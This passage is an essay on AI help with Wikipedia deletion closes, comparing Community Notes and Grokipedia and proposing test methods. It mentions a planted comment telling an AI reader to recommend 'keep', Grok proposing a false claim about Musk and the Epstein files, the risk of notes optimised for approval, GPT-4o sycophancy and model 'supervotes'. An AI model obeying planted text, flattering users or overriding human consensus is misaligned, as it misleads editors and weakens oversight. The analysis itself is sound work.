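Retrieving more cases solves only part of this. Chen and Zhang found that results from one or three cases were erratic and that accuracy levelled off as the number grew, at a different point for each group. Fifteen cases would probably include both AfDs. But if 11 of them were "keeps" from before the guideline changed and four were "deletes" from after it, a majority vote would favour keeping because of how long the old guideline had been in force.

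Text similarity is also a poor guide to which differences matter. Two discussions about stations in the same county may share most of their vocabulary, while the fact that one station was a relay takes up only half a sentence. Because the model is given each old outcome before it judges relevance, it could accept the cases that support a conclusion it already favours. A closer who chose cases this way would be casting a supervote, which means deciding by their own view instead of the discussion's consensus.

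### Bringing the conflict into view

To find precedents that disagree, the system could retrieve the most similar AfDs for each outcome ("keep", "delete" and "no consensus") instead of the 15 most similar overall. Both station precedents would then appear, even if one had a much lower similarity score. But if editors had deleted 40 such articles and kept one, showing one of each would make a settled practice look evenly divided, so the system also has to give the totals.

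Each case needs a date and the wording of the rule that applied then. Editors kept the station's article, the guideline was tightened, and editors later deleted the article. This sequence explains most of the conflict between the two decisions. Dating cases is better than discarding all those from before a rule change. The older deletion discussion no longer shows that a broadcasting licence counts in a station's favour, but it may still show how editors treat a newspaper feature based on publicity material, because the change didn't affect that question.

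If the accepted precedents still support different decisions, the system should stop and report the conflict. Chen and Zhang note that such a conflict would require further reasoning and deliberation in a court, but they chose a simpler rule. They did not ask for explanations because of the work of writing them, which is hardly a concern with an LLM. A model could identify the fact on which two cases differ and report whether anyone in the discussion had disputed that fact's importance.

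Jev's confidence scores were useful in general. In the six large subreddits, it was right 79.5 per cent of the time when its confidence was at least 0.8, against 65.1 per cent overall. But a model's confidence depends on what it has been shown, so a high score does not mean it has seen every relevant case. A model shown only the older Articles for Deletion discussion might be very sure of "keep".

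A useful report on the radio station would fit in a short paragraph. In the older deletion discussion, editors kept the article under a guideline they have since tightened. In the newer one, they deleted an article under the present guideline, but a participant argues that the case differs because it involved a relay station. The search found no case under the present guideline about a station that makes its own programmes. The editor closing the discussion could check each of these statements in a few minutes.

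None of these studies tested these changes, and they would give people more to read. A closer should not rely on a third AfD that no participant mentioned. Running the same search on the second day of the discussion would let participants say whether the comparison holds.

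## Community Notes and Grokipedia: who makes the final decision

Community Notes and Grokipedia divide this work between AI and people in opposite ways. On Community Notes, the fact-checking programme of the social network X, AI programs can draft notes, but people's ratings determine whether the notes appear. On Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in 2025, people can propose changes, but the company's LLM, Grok, decides whether to make them. The same company, now called SpaceXAI, runs both, and its own note-writing program also uses Grok. The difference therefore comes more from the job the model is given than from who built it.

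### How ratings become a decision

Community Notes contributors write short notes on posts they consider misleading. Other contributors rate each note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X does not simply count the ratings. As Li, De and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, a scoring model tries to predict every rating from four parts:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

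The constant μ reflects how readily people in general rate notes as helpful. The rater term, i_u, is higher for someone who likes most notes. The numbers f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The model infers these positions from past ratings, so nobody has to declare their politics. When the rater and the note are on the same side, the product of f_u and f_n is positive, which raises the predicted rating. The note term, i_n, is the note's remaining appeal after the model adjusts for generous raters and shared viewpoints. X shows the note if this term is high enough.

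Suppose a "helpful" rating counts as 1 and a "not helpful" rating counts as 0. Suppose also that μ is 0.2, every rater term is zero, and the threshold is 0.40, a figure the published algorithm has used. Half the raters have a viewpoint of +1 and the other half have a viewpoint of −1.

| | Average rating from +1 raters | Average rating from −1 raters | f_n | i_n | Appears? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
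| Broadly liked note | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Divisive note | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | No |

The midpoint of the two averages, 0.5, equals μ + i_n. Since μ is 0.2, the divisive note's own term, i_n, is 0.3. If 90 of its 100 raters were on the +1 side, 90 per cent of raters would have called it helpful, but it would still score 0.3 and stay hidden. The real system estimates all the terms together and penalises notes with few ratings, so its scores would not match this simple calculation exactly.

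Unlike a vote count, the formula protects against a crowd from one side. But it takes no account of raters' reasons, as a closer looking for rough consensus would. A well-sourced correction that one side dislikes stays hidden, and a mistake that both sides believe could be shown. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) objects that the model gives all raters equal influence once it has accounted for ideology. A rater who opened the source therefore has no more influence than one who liked the tone.

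### AI programs that draft the notes

X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025. Members of the public can build one, under rules set out by Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, who work on the system at SpaceXAI. A new program must pass automated checks on its 50 latest notes for working links, abusive language and likely helpfulness. After that, its daily allowance depends on its hit rate:

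hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated not helpful) ÷ all notes counted

A hit rate of 10 per cent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 per cent allows the maximum of 500. Human writers have no such quota. On average, 10.4 per cent of their notes are rated helpful and 9.0 per cent not helpful, which gives a hit rate of 1.4 per cent.

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), an independent field test, found that 13.07 per cent of its program's notes reached helpful status, compared with 18.02 per cent of human notes. Fewer of the program's notes ended up rated not helpful, at 1.12 per cent against 4.13 per cent for people. The lower success rate is weak evidence that the program's notes were worse, because it posted later than human writers and so collected fewer ratings, which the scoring penalises. The program also had a higher share of notes rated helpful than 84.7 per cent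 of individual human writers, probably because a small number of skilled people write many of the successful human notes.

X's own program, the Community Writer, has since become the largest single source of notes. In June 2026 it produced 41 per cent of proposed notes and 52 per cent of those that appeared, and used 22 per cent of all ratings. Miller and colleagues also report that the daily number of helpful notes, from people and AI together, rose 86 per cent in the year or so after AI writers arrived.

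The Community Writer handles precedent more cautiously than the moderation systems that voted on past cases. Before it submits a draft, one of its filters compares the draft with the 100 most recent notes that succeeded and the 100 most recent that failed. The filter's instructions allow it to reject the draft only for repeating a specific, identifiable mistake. If the filter misreads a past case, X loses one draft, and human writers can still propose their own.

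People decide which notes appear, but software increasingly decides which notes they can rate. On the largest feed of candidate posts, a model that predicts whether a note will succeed discards about five posts in six, including roughly a quarter of the feed's posts on which a human-written note later succeeded. Another model withdraws the program's own notes when early ratings look poor, sometimes after only three. Human writers may also delete their notes, and withdrawal saves volunteers' time, but the model withdraws notes based on a prediction of the raters' verdict before they have reached one.

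### The designers' four concerns

Li and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, identified four risks before X admitted the first AI writer. The most serious is that a model rewarded for high ratings may learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong. The Community Writer comes close to this arrangement, because one of its two writing models learned from what people had found helpful. Like the Habermas Machine, it selects text for predicted approval. Miller and colleagues measure ratings, speed and views, but not accuracy. They cite a 2024 check that found 97 per cent of a set of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but people wrote those notes before X admitted AI writers.

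Another concern is that people may stop writing notes. In June 2026, 42 per cent of posts with a helpful note had only AI-written proposals. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw the AI note and felt no need for an alternative. But people may instead have given up trying to be first, since the Community Writer was first on 60 per cent of the posts where it competed with another writer. Human writers still matter, because 30 per cent of posts with a helpful note had no AI proposal.

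The designers also worried that notes would converge on one bland, inoffensive style, and that machines would write more notes than people could rate. The quotas limit the volume, but 54 per cent of the notes without a verdict still have fewer than the ten ratings a note effectively needs to be shown. To help raters catch persuasive errors, Li and colleagues suggest having one AI attack a note and another defend it, with a person judging between them.

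X also lets people influence the drafting through Collaborative Notes, introduced in February 2026. Grok drafts a note on a flagged post and revises it in response to contributors' ratings and written suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) treats it as an open question whether this feedback improves the notes.

### What Grok accepts and rejects

Readers of Grokipedia cannot edit articles directly. Logged-in users suggest changes through a form, usually attached to a highlighted passage, and Grok approves or rejects them. *Elon Musk's 'Grokipedia' cites Wikipedia as a source* (Paoli, 2025) reports that Musk says he wants Grok to remove falsehoods, correct half-truths and add missing context. That aim does little to help users predict a decision. Hart (2025) tried the system for The Verge and reported in *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2* that the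 site had no guidelines on style, sources or procedure, and that many requests were a mess.

Grok gives reasons for its editing decisions on Grokipedia. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), based on an analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center, describes a suggestion that a politician's article mention her refusal of a television interview. Grok rejected it because it would "dilute focus on notable events with transient social media engagement". An experienced Wikipedia editor might well reject it for the same reason, citing the rule on due weight. A Grokipedia user who disagreed would have no published rule to cite in response.

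The rejected suggestion had come from Grok. By early 2026 the model was making more than three-quarters of all suggestions and also deciding which suggestions to accept. It accepted about two-thirds of its own and 70 per cent of those from people, which shows no obvious favouritism, although the two sets may differ in quality. Grok made one proposal, the day after the release of a batch of files about Jeffrey Epstein, to state that Musk had never been mentioned in the Epstein files, although he appears several times in that batch.

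The wording of a request seems to affect the result. Hart found opposite decisions on similar requests that users had phrased differently. *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026) describes how a Wikipedia editor using the pseudonym Virginia Belmont tried to get a false claim removed, citing one of Savage's blog posts as evidence, and succeeded by reframing the request. These are individual cases, and nobody appears to have measured consistency by sending Grok the same request in many wordings. But they suggest a weakness in the procedure, because the person making the request also writes the account of the case that the model reads.

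### A log that changed afterwards

In November 2025 PolitiFact reported that Grokipedia's readers could not see what edits had been made and that it was unclear who corrected errors. Researchers had more access through a data interface, which *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) used to collect 13,116 suggestions from the site's first four weeks, along with Grok's feedback on them. Ordinary users later got a log of suggestions, decisions and reasons. According to Hart, they had to scroll through it in a small pop-up window and could not sort it.

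The log later became unreliable. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, compared current entries with copies the Tow Center had saved. Many suggestions once listed as accepted now appeared as rejected, with the message "Highlighted section not found". The likely cause was a mass rewrite of articles on 14 March, which removed the passages the suggestions pointed to. The log had shown ten suggestions as approved for the article on the actress Prunella Scales. Nine of them now appeared as rejected, although the article seemed to include their changes.

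Decisions then stopped. DiResta and Robertson found none after late April 2026 across 34,519 pages, and 13,002 suggestions were pending when they published in August. They submitted the fact that SpaceX had gone public to check whether Grok was only avoiding sensitive topics, and that suggestion was left pending too. Before the freeze, Grok had approved 76.5 per cent of factual updates. The true share may have been higher, since the relabelling turned some approvals into rejections. Updates, including those requested by users, resumed in September 2026.

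The published research does not establish what instructions Grok follows when it reviews a suggestion, whether staff ever overrule it, or how many of the changes it accepted were correct. A 70 per cent acceptance rate could result from careful review of mostly good suggestions or from Grok accepting claims too readily. The company did not publicly explain the freeze to users while it lasted.

### The two systems on five points

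| | Community Notes | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Human raters, through a fixed formula | Grok |
| Published rule | Open scoring code and data | A general aim; no editing guidelines when The Verge looked |
| Reasons | Optional tags such as "Incorrect information" | A written explanation from Grok |
| Appeal | More ratings, or a rival note | Another request to Grok |
| How disagreement appears | In public rating data; readers of the post see no note | As separate suggestions in a log, with no discussion page |

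Grokipedia gives more specific reasons for its decisions than Community Notes does. A Community Notes writer whose note fails may learn that raters found the sourcing weak, but nobody has to explain which source was weak or why. Grok's explanations are at least specific enough to dispute, though they may not describe what produced the decision.

Neither system handles disagreement as well as a good Wikipedia close. Community Notes gives the same status, "needs more ratings", to a note that has divided its raters and a note that hardly anyone has seen. A Wikipedia closer would record "no consensus" for the first and probably relist the second. On Grokipedia, suppose one user asks Grok to remove the invented radio station's history-book source and another asks it to give the source more space. Grok could rule on each request separately, and neither user would have to answer the other. An outsider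 would have to infer from the log that the two users disagreed.

### Speed, volume and factions

The first argument for letting an AI decide is speed. In the early months, Grok took a median of about three minutes to decide, according to the Tow Center's data. In Li and Bakker's study, the human notes that reached helpful status took a median of 5.9 hours to do so, and a Wikipedia deletion discussion lasts a week. That difference matters to someone whose biography contains a false claim. An AI can also handle more articles. Grokipedia had more than six million by August 2026, far more than its few thousand early contributors could have reviewed.

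Fast decisions are worth less when they depend on one company choosing to keep the system running, as the five-month freeze showed. Because the whole process stopped, the freeze is poor evidence about Grok's judgement, but it is a reason not to give a single operator the only means of correction. Community Notes shows that machines can write most of the drafts without deciding which are published, although raters' time then limits how many drafts get a decision.

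Supporters also argue that an AI has no quarrels with other editors. The Cornell Review's *Musk Launches Grokipedia, an AI-written Encyclopedia* describes a Wikipedia dispute between editors who had been removing boosterism from university articles and fans of the University of Miami's football team. The dispute made Cornell's article so unstable that it lost its "featured" rating in 2008. Musk claims that using a bot eliminates such toxic interactions.

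Grokipedia removes the arguments between volunteers, but people with an interest in an article still have a reason to push for changes. The Tow Center found that some suggestions were attempts to bias articles politically, and DiResta and Robertson found that 13 people had made 42.6 per cent of all human requests. A small group can therefore still dominate, and its opponents have no talk page where they can respond. DiResta, in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, dismissed the arrangement at launch as just a suggestion box.

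Grokipedia's owner, Musk, may also have views. Ryan McGrady, a researcher quoted by CJR, calls Grokipedia "unambiguously one person's encyclopedia project", and the same article cites a New York Times analysis that found Musk had previously manipulated Grok's answers case by case. It is unclear how far he can affect decisions on Grokipedia. Community Notes deals with factions more directly, by requiring support from people who usually disagree. Outsiders can also check whether X followed its own rule by rerunning the published code on the published ratings.

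## What a model should do when asked to summarise, weigh or close

Community Notes and Grokipedia set in advance whether a model drafts or decides. A general-purpose model has no preset role when a Wikipedia editor pastes in a deletion discussion and asks for help. The editor may want a summary, an assessment of the arguments or a finished close, and may have taken part in the dispute.

### Four possible standards

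Under the strictest standard, a model declines to judge. Wikipedia's advice on closing discussions says that anyone who does not fully understand a discussion should leave it to somebody else, and that the ultimate test of a closer is whether the community trusts them. No model has earned that trust yet, and a model that declines cannot add a false statement to the record. But declining leaves a volunteer to read several hundred comments without help, and that volunteer may ask a less careful model instead.

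A model could instead describe the discussion and stop there. This fits the principle that closers report what others decided, and readers can check a description against the page. But the volunteer still has to decide how much each argument counts, which is the hardest part.

If the model also recommends a result, the closer has a specific proposal to disagree with. The reasons given for it show which steps depend on judgement, such as whether to discount three comments that give little reasoning. Existing advice for closers suggests a similar kind of help, that beginners ask an experienced closer to check their work. But a tired volunteer may adopt the model's recommendation without testing it.

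The most permissive standard lets the model close the discussion, subject to appeal. The model would be fast and could apply the same threshold to every article, unlike the two Chinese Wikipedia administrators who leaned in opposite directions. Its mistakes would have to be corrected on appeal. English Wikipedia has about 33 deletion discussions a day, or 12,000 a year, so a model that was wrong 5 per cent of the time would produce about 600 bad closes a year. Some would hurt newcomers who have never heard of deletion review. Reviewers also ask only whether a close was reasonable, so they might uphold a wrong close if it was well written.

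### The case against letting a model decide

*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) examines projects that used LLMs to summarise opinions, combine them into group statements, stand in for voters or facilitate debate. It judges these uses by six things democracy is supposed to provide: equal standing, control over those in power, participation, peaceful settlement of conflicts, changes of mind through debate, and better decisions.

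Summarising is a fairly suitable task for a model, provided the summaries are accurate. Lazar and Manuali cite an analysis of public comments to a US government agency in which LLMs often changed the meaning in subtle but significant ways. They would hold a model to a higher standard than a human summariser, because a person can answer for mistakes and different people's biases tend to cancel out, while one model can repeat the same bias in a vast number of cases. They also point out that most summaries help one side more than the other. If the other side can easily challenge a summary's accuracy, it has a ready reason to reject anything based on it.

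Lazar and Manuali object that someone who loses by an LLM's verdict cannot inspect the procedure, reproduce it reliably or rule out that somebody manipulated the model. A person outvoted in a show of hands has at least seen how the result came about, and so has some reason to accept it. They conclude that procedures for settling competing claims must be "fair, simple, secure, transparent and contestable", and that LLMs cannot meet these conditions at present and arguably never will. They would keep LLMs out of formal decisions and use them to help people find information and follow public debate.

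The argument needs some adjustment for Wikipedia, because human closes don't meet all five conditions either. Weighing arguments by policy is not simple, and two careful closers can reach different results. But editors get a written justification that they can compare with the discussion, and they can question the closer about it.

A model can write a justification too. In a lopsided discussion, that might be enough, since the reasons lead to the same result whoever writes them. But in the invented radio-station discussion, good reasons support both "no consensus" and "delete", so something besides the stated reasons decides between them. Editors can look for it in a human closer's past edits and closes, but in a model it might be a phrase in a prompt that nobody else has seen. Lazar and Manuali's objection is therefore strongest for contested cases, where closers also most need help.

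### Backlogs, reversals, signatures and consent

Four replies are available. They are inferences from how Wikipedia works and do not come from a published response to Lazar and Manuali.

About a third of the RfCs that Jane Im's team studied had gone stale, so a supporter of AI closes could argue that the realistic alternative is often no close at all. But writing closing statements faster would not address causes such as bickering, and an AI summary could shorten the closer's work while leaving the decision to the closer.

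A better reply is that mistakes can be reversed. An administrator can restore a deleted article in moments, and Lazar and Manuali accept that equality and control matter much more when a state uses force than when people set norms for chatbots. But according to the advice on closing, a poor close on a contentious subject can cause days or weeks of needless debate before editors overturn it. If a close takes seconds to generate and a review takes a week, the people who object bear the burden of a mistake. The reply works for routine cases, where few people will object.

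When a human signs the close, the community again has someone who can answer questions and lose its trust. This works only if that person has read the discussion. A signature on an unread draft is worse than an openly automatic close, because readers will assume somebody checked.

The strongest reply is that editors could consent to AI closes. If they debated the practice in a well-attended request for comment and adopted it, they would have authorised it much as a club authorises its voting rules, and they could withdraw it later. The losing editor in a borderline case still could not find out what had decided the model's result. But a community may knowingly accept an imperfect procedure, and Wikipedia's present one is also imperfect.

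Together, the replies justify using a model's draft if the community has agreed to such drafts and an uninvolved person reads the discussion and signs the close, but not leaving a contested discussion to the model alone.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI issued a new version of its *Model Spec*, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The document ranks instructions in a "chain of command". Nobody in a conversation can override the top level, but developers or users can change many of the lower ones (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定*, 2026).

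Under the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should approach questions objectively by default, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one because it guesses that they would like it. If an editor asks for a summary and mentions disliking small radio stations, the summary should therefore be the same as it would have been without that remark.

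OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version, instructed the model to present the strongest arguments for each position and to give each position attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. That is sensible for a question about taxes, but a closer applies a different standard. The person asking should therefore name the closer's standard, though a good model would apply it without being told.

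Under the same 2025 version, quoted text and web pages carried no authority of their own. This helps protect against a participant planting a comment that tells any AI reading the page to recommend "keep". But Wikipedia's guidelines also reach the model as quoted text. The model applies them because the user has asked for help with a Wikipedia close, and the chain of command has no level for the community that wrote them. The October version fills part of this gap. 日本時事新聞 describes a new principle that the model should follow the social and professional norms of the setting and care for the people who rely on the result as well as the user. On Wikipedia, those norms include having an uninvolved editor close the discussion.

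OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for good judgement that stays faithful to human intent and oversight when instructions don't cover a case. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage that comes close to describing a supervote. A model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency by substituting its own judgement. It may raise a consideration that a person has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have made. In a close, the model should therefore tell the closer about a problem and not change the result itself.

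Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should act and why. An honest and fair-minded model would presumably report the losing arguments properly. But it could not work out from good character alone whether Wikipedia's editors want a machine to close their discussions, or how much weight to give a deletion discussion from before a rule change. A company writing for every possible use could hardly settle such questions, so the community has to answer them.

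These texts also do not guarantee that models will follow them. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' specifications, gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, or too eager to please its users. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the new version. Mowshowitz adds that many of the new version's added examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on difficult cases.

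### A summary of the radio-station discussion

The standards for the three tasks below combine Wikipedia's advice with the reasoning above. Neither Wikipedia nor a developer has adopted them in this form. A summary for someone about to close the radio-station discussion could read:

> Twelve editors disagreed about whether a regional newspaper feature and half a page in a local history book amount to significant independent coverage. Four argued that they do, and one of them added that newspapers rarely cover rival media, so editors should not read the guideline too strictly. Five argued for deletion, saying that the feature came mostly from the station's publicity and that half a page is too little. A keep commenter replied that the reporter had also interviewed former staff, but nobody answered the objection about the book. The other three wanted to keep the article because editors had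 kept similar ones. One earlier discussion ended in "keep", and a later one, held after the guideline changed, ended in "delete". A keep commenter considered the later case different because that station only relayed another station's programmes.

A real version would link each statement to the comment behind it and include the sources and other elements that Wikipedians asked for in interviews. The numbers are harmless once the discussion is over, but a summary posted before then should leave them out.

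Writing that five editors "pointed out" that half a page is too little would endorse their view, while "argued" only attributes it to them. Only one person made the remark about rival media, but it gets its own sentence because nobody else questioned how strictly to read the guideline. The summary gives no verdict and does not call either side's case strong.

### A weighing that shows its steps

A weighing has to go further, since the closer wants to know what follows from the arguments. It should still let the closer reject one step without having to start again:

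> The current notability guideline requires significant independent coverage. Three keep comments get no weight because they cite earlier outcomes and do not mention this station's sources, which leaves four comments for keeping and five for deletion. Giving those three half weight would make the figures 5.5 and 5, but neither count decides the matter. Editors kept a similar article before an RfC tightened the guideline, so that result is little help in applying the present wording. They deleted another article under the present wording, but it concerned a relay station, and the participants did not settle whether that difference matters. The recommended close is no consensus, because nine editors addressed the sources and were almost evenly split on a question of interpretation. The strongest opposing close is delete, because the delete side tested both sources against the current guideline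 and nobody answered its objection to the book. A closer who thinks this leaves the keep side without an adequate second source could find a consensus to delete.

The opposing close is the most useful part because it shows the closer that the result depends largely on how to interpret the silence about the book. A closer given only one conclusion and the steps leading to it could miss this. Perhaps the keep side had no answer, or perhaps nobody came back to the page. The closer can check when the objection appeared and decide.

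The model should also write the opposing close as strongly as its supporters would. A user can check this by asking the model to redo the weighing with "delete" as the recommendation. If the case for "delete" becomes much more persuasive, the first version understated it.

The same care applies to sources. According to the advice on closing, closers may check sources when necessary but should avoid any analysis of reliability that could be controversial. A model may confirm that the book contains half a page on the station, but it should not add its own opinion that half a page is enough, because that is what the participants were arguing about.

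### A draft close for somebody else to sign

A draft close, unlike a weighing, is ready to post, so someone could easily post it unread. A model should write one only for an uninvolved person, and only where the community allows it. Wikipedia has no rule on AI-written closes, so an editor could reasonably argue that they are allowed. But the community generally prefers human decisions, and a close is worth little if half the participants reject how it was made. For now, a model asked for a Wikipedia close should explain this and offer a weighing instead.

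If editors did approve such drafts, one might read:

> Draft for review by an uninvolved closer. This is not a decision.
>
> There is no consensus, so the article stays by default. Editors who examined the newspaper feature and the history book disagreed about whether they amount to significant coverage. The objection to the book went unanswered, but with opinion this evenly divided it does not establish a consensus to delete. Comments that relied only on earlier outcomes received no weight. The earlier "keep" predates the present guideline, and editors disagreed about whether the later "delete", which concerned a relay station, was comparable.
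>
> An AI model drafted this statement. [The closer adds the model's name, says what they checked and signs.]

The model leaves the last line blank because it cannot know whether the closer will read the discussion, and a prewritten statement that they had would make the disclosure worthless. The closer should also decide on a provisional result before opening the draft. Otherwise, they may sign it only because it sounds plausible.

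If a model's help in writing a close is disclosed, some editors will challenge the close for that reason alone. Hiding the help would cause more trouble if discovered, and participants need to know about the model to ask what instructions it received. The closer of the January 2024 RfC on LLM text disclosed their software and their method of weighing, so disclosure has at least one precedent on Wikipedia.

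### When the person asking took part

Suppose one of the five delete commenters asks a model to write a close that finds a consensus to delete. The request is explicit, so the rule against guessing what users want to hear does not cover it, and the 2025 *Model Spec* allowed the model to argue one side when asked. But a close is presented as an uninvolved reader's finding, so a one-sided one would mislead everybody else on the page.

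The wording of OpenAI's texts doesn't fully prevent this. In the 2025 version, users could override the default rule against misleading third parties, and Newsroom America describes the new principle about social norms as a default too. A participant could therefore claim to have switched off both. That reading defeats the purpose of the rules, since the people they protect aren't in the conversation to object. OpenAI wants the model to read the *Model Spec* for its intent as well as its wording, so the better reading is that the model should refuse to write the close.

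It can still help in other ways. According to Wikipedia's advice on closing discussions, a person who wants to influence the outcome should join the discussion as a participant. The model can help such a person test their argument or find the relevant policy, provided that the comment they post expresses their own thinking. The following division is a proposal, not an existing rule:

| Who asks | Summary | Weighing | Draft close |
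|---|---|---|---|
| Uninvolved editor | Yes | Yes, with the strongest opposing close | Where the community allows it |
| Participant | Yes, with their involvement stated | For private use, with their involvement stated | No |
| Nobody (an agent acting on its own) | No | No | No |

A private weighing can help by persuading a participant that an appeal would fail, or that the other side has a point they had missed. But the participant could also delete the note about their involvement and post the result as a neutral assessment, and the model cannot prevent this.

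Often the model cannot tell who is asking. It can ask whether the person commented, and it should ask before drafting a close, but people can lie. They can also repeat a neutral request until they get the answer they want. If a model recommends "delete" in 30 per cent of its runs on a borderline case, the chance of at least one "delete" in five independent runs is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

Even if all five answers are honest and well reasoned, the one the participant chooses to post would still be misleading. So a closer should ignore any weighing a participant supplies, however balanced it looks, make a new request, and either keep the first answer or report how the answers varied.

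### When the wording defeats the purpose

The keep commenter's point about rival media is an argument from the spirit of the rule. A model asked to weigh the discussion has to take it seriously because a participant made it, even though the guideline's purpose is in dispute.

The model should first read the RfC that tightened the guideline to find out what the community intended. If participants discussed the shortage of press coverage and tightened the rule anyway, the strict result is deliberate, and one commenter in a small AfD cannot undo it. If nobody mentioned the problem, the wording may have an unintended effect, and the argument for an exception is stronger.

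The model should next consider how other editors in the AfD responded to the argument. Only one person made it and nobody took it up, so the model should weigh it, but it cannot decide the result. If eight of the nine editors who discussed the sources had instead agreed, with reasons, to make an exception to the guideline for this station, the model should report a consensus to keep, unless the exception conflicts with a wider decision that the eight had no power to change. Recommending "delete" would overrule them by applying a rule they had considered and set aside.

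### When nobody raised the argument

A capable model reading the discussion may well find a weakness in the keep side's point about rival media, because a newspaper did run a feature on this station. The delete side never raised this objection. The model could properly raise it in a comment, where the keep side could reply that one feature in 40 years supports their point. If the model raised it while weighing the arguments, nobody could reply, and if it decided the result, the model would have cast a supervote.

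The same limit applies to the spirit of a rule. If no participant had mentioned rival media, a model should not introduce the idea to save the article, even if it knew of the problem from Wikipedia's essay on media notability. A closer may apply a site-wide consensus that nobody mentioned, including "Ignore all rules", but that rule only authorises exceptions in general. A participant still has to argue that this station deserves one.

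A strict ban on using information from outside the discussion would sometimes produce absurd results. Suppose a vandal removed an article's six best sources the day before the nomination, and all 12 participants judged what was left. The discussion clearly supports deletion, but the closer is supposed to respect the spirit of policy as well as its wording. A model that finds the missing sources in the page history should tell the closer about them in a note separate from the weighing, and say that they did not come from the discussion. No participant has assessed these sources, so the model should not use them to recommend "keep". It should instead recommend restoring them and extending the discussion so that the participants can judge the full article.

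## How to test a model on disputed decisions

Anyone with a few hundred archived discussions and some patient closers can check whether a model meets the standards proposed for summaries, weighings and draft closes. Most of the effort goes into choosing the discussions and deciding what counts as a correct answer.

### Choosing the discussions

The discussions used for testing should have closed after the model's training data ends. Wikipedia's archives are public, so a model may have read an older discussion and its close and could repeat the result from memory. The deletion discussions that Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke collected stop in 2024, so they are a risky test for most current models. A model with web search could also look up the result, so the tester should save each page as it stood just before the close and keep the model from searching anything newer.

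A few months of deletion discussions on English Wikipedia provide plenty of material. A random sample would consist mostly of easy cases, so a tester might draw half the set at random and half from contested discussions, such as those where support for keeping the article fell between 30 and 70 per cent, participants cited conflicting precedents, or somebody appealed. A tester can also find hard cases by giving the discussions to several models and picking those on which they disagree. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a Meta study of nine LLMs used as judges, found that, among predictors that needed little computation, such disagreement best predicted which verdicts would change under pressure.

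The random and contested halves of the test need separate scores. If a model is right in 95 per cent of the random cases and 60 per cent of the contested ones, its average of 77.5 per cent understates its accuracy in ordinary use and overstates it on hard cases. An editor who wants help with a hard case needs the score for contested cases.

### Who decides what the right answer was

The original close records only one person's judgement, and an appeal adds a second opinion. If reviewers overturned a close because of its reasoning rather than new sources, the outcome was probably wrong. If they upheld it, the outcome was reasonable, though a different one might have been reasonable too.

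Appealed closes are an unrepresentative sample. Newcomers often don't know that deletion review exists, so the decisions they lose rarely reach it. An editor who dislikes a "keep" can wait and nominate the article again, while someone who dislikes a "delete" has fewer options, so appeals probably over-represent deletions. People are also more likely to appeal closes that are poorly explained or that concern subjects they care about. A test built only on appeals would miss mistakes that nobody challenged.

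Independent panels avoid much of this. Five experienced closers could each read the saved page without seeing the original close or each other's answers, then record an outcome, their reasons and any other outcome they would accept. At 20 minutes per discussion, the five would need about 167 hours in total to read 100 contested cases, which is a lot to ask of volunteers. Routine cases could keep their original labels, with the panel checking a small sample.

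It would be much cheaper to use a panel of LLMs, but their mistakes overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges. The usual formula for correlated measurements gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

The overlap was even greater among the most accurate models, including those from different companies. Agreement among ten models on "delete" is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among ten closers who decided separately, unless the closers also share habits.

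### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose the panel labels 200 cases as 120 "delete", 50 "keep" and 30 "no consensus". A model that always answers "delete" agrees with the panel on 60 per cent of cases, regardless of their content. Cohen's kappa, which is also used to score outcome predictors, corrects for agreement expected by chance. To calculate chance agreement, the tester multiplies the panel's share of each outcome by the model's share of the same outcome and adds the results. For this model, chance agreement is 0.60 × 1, or 60 per cent, which equals its actual agreement, so its kappa is zero.

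Two better models, also invented, each get 160 cases right:

| Model | Accuracy | Chance agreement | Kappa | "No consensus" cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "delete" | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Answers "delete" 140 times and "keep" 60 times | 80% | 49.5% | 0.60 | 0 of 30 |
| Uses each outcome as often as the panel | 80% | 44.5% | 0.64 | 20 of 30 |

For the model in the last row, chance agreement is 0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 0.445, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.445) ÷ 0.555. This is only slightly higher than the kappa of the model above it, which never recognised a deadlock. Kappa corrects well for guessing, but the tester still has to check each outcome separately.

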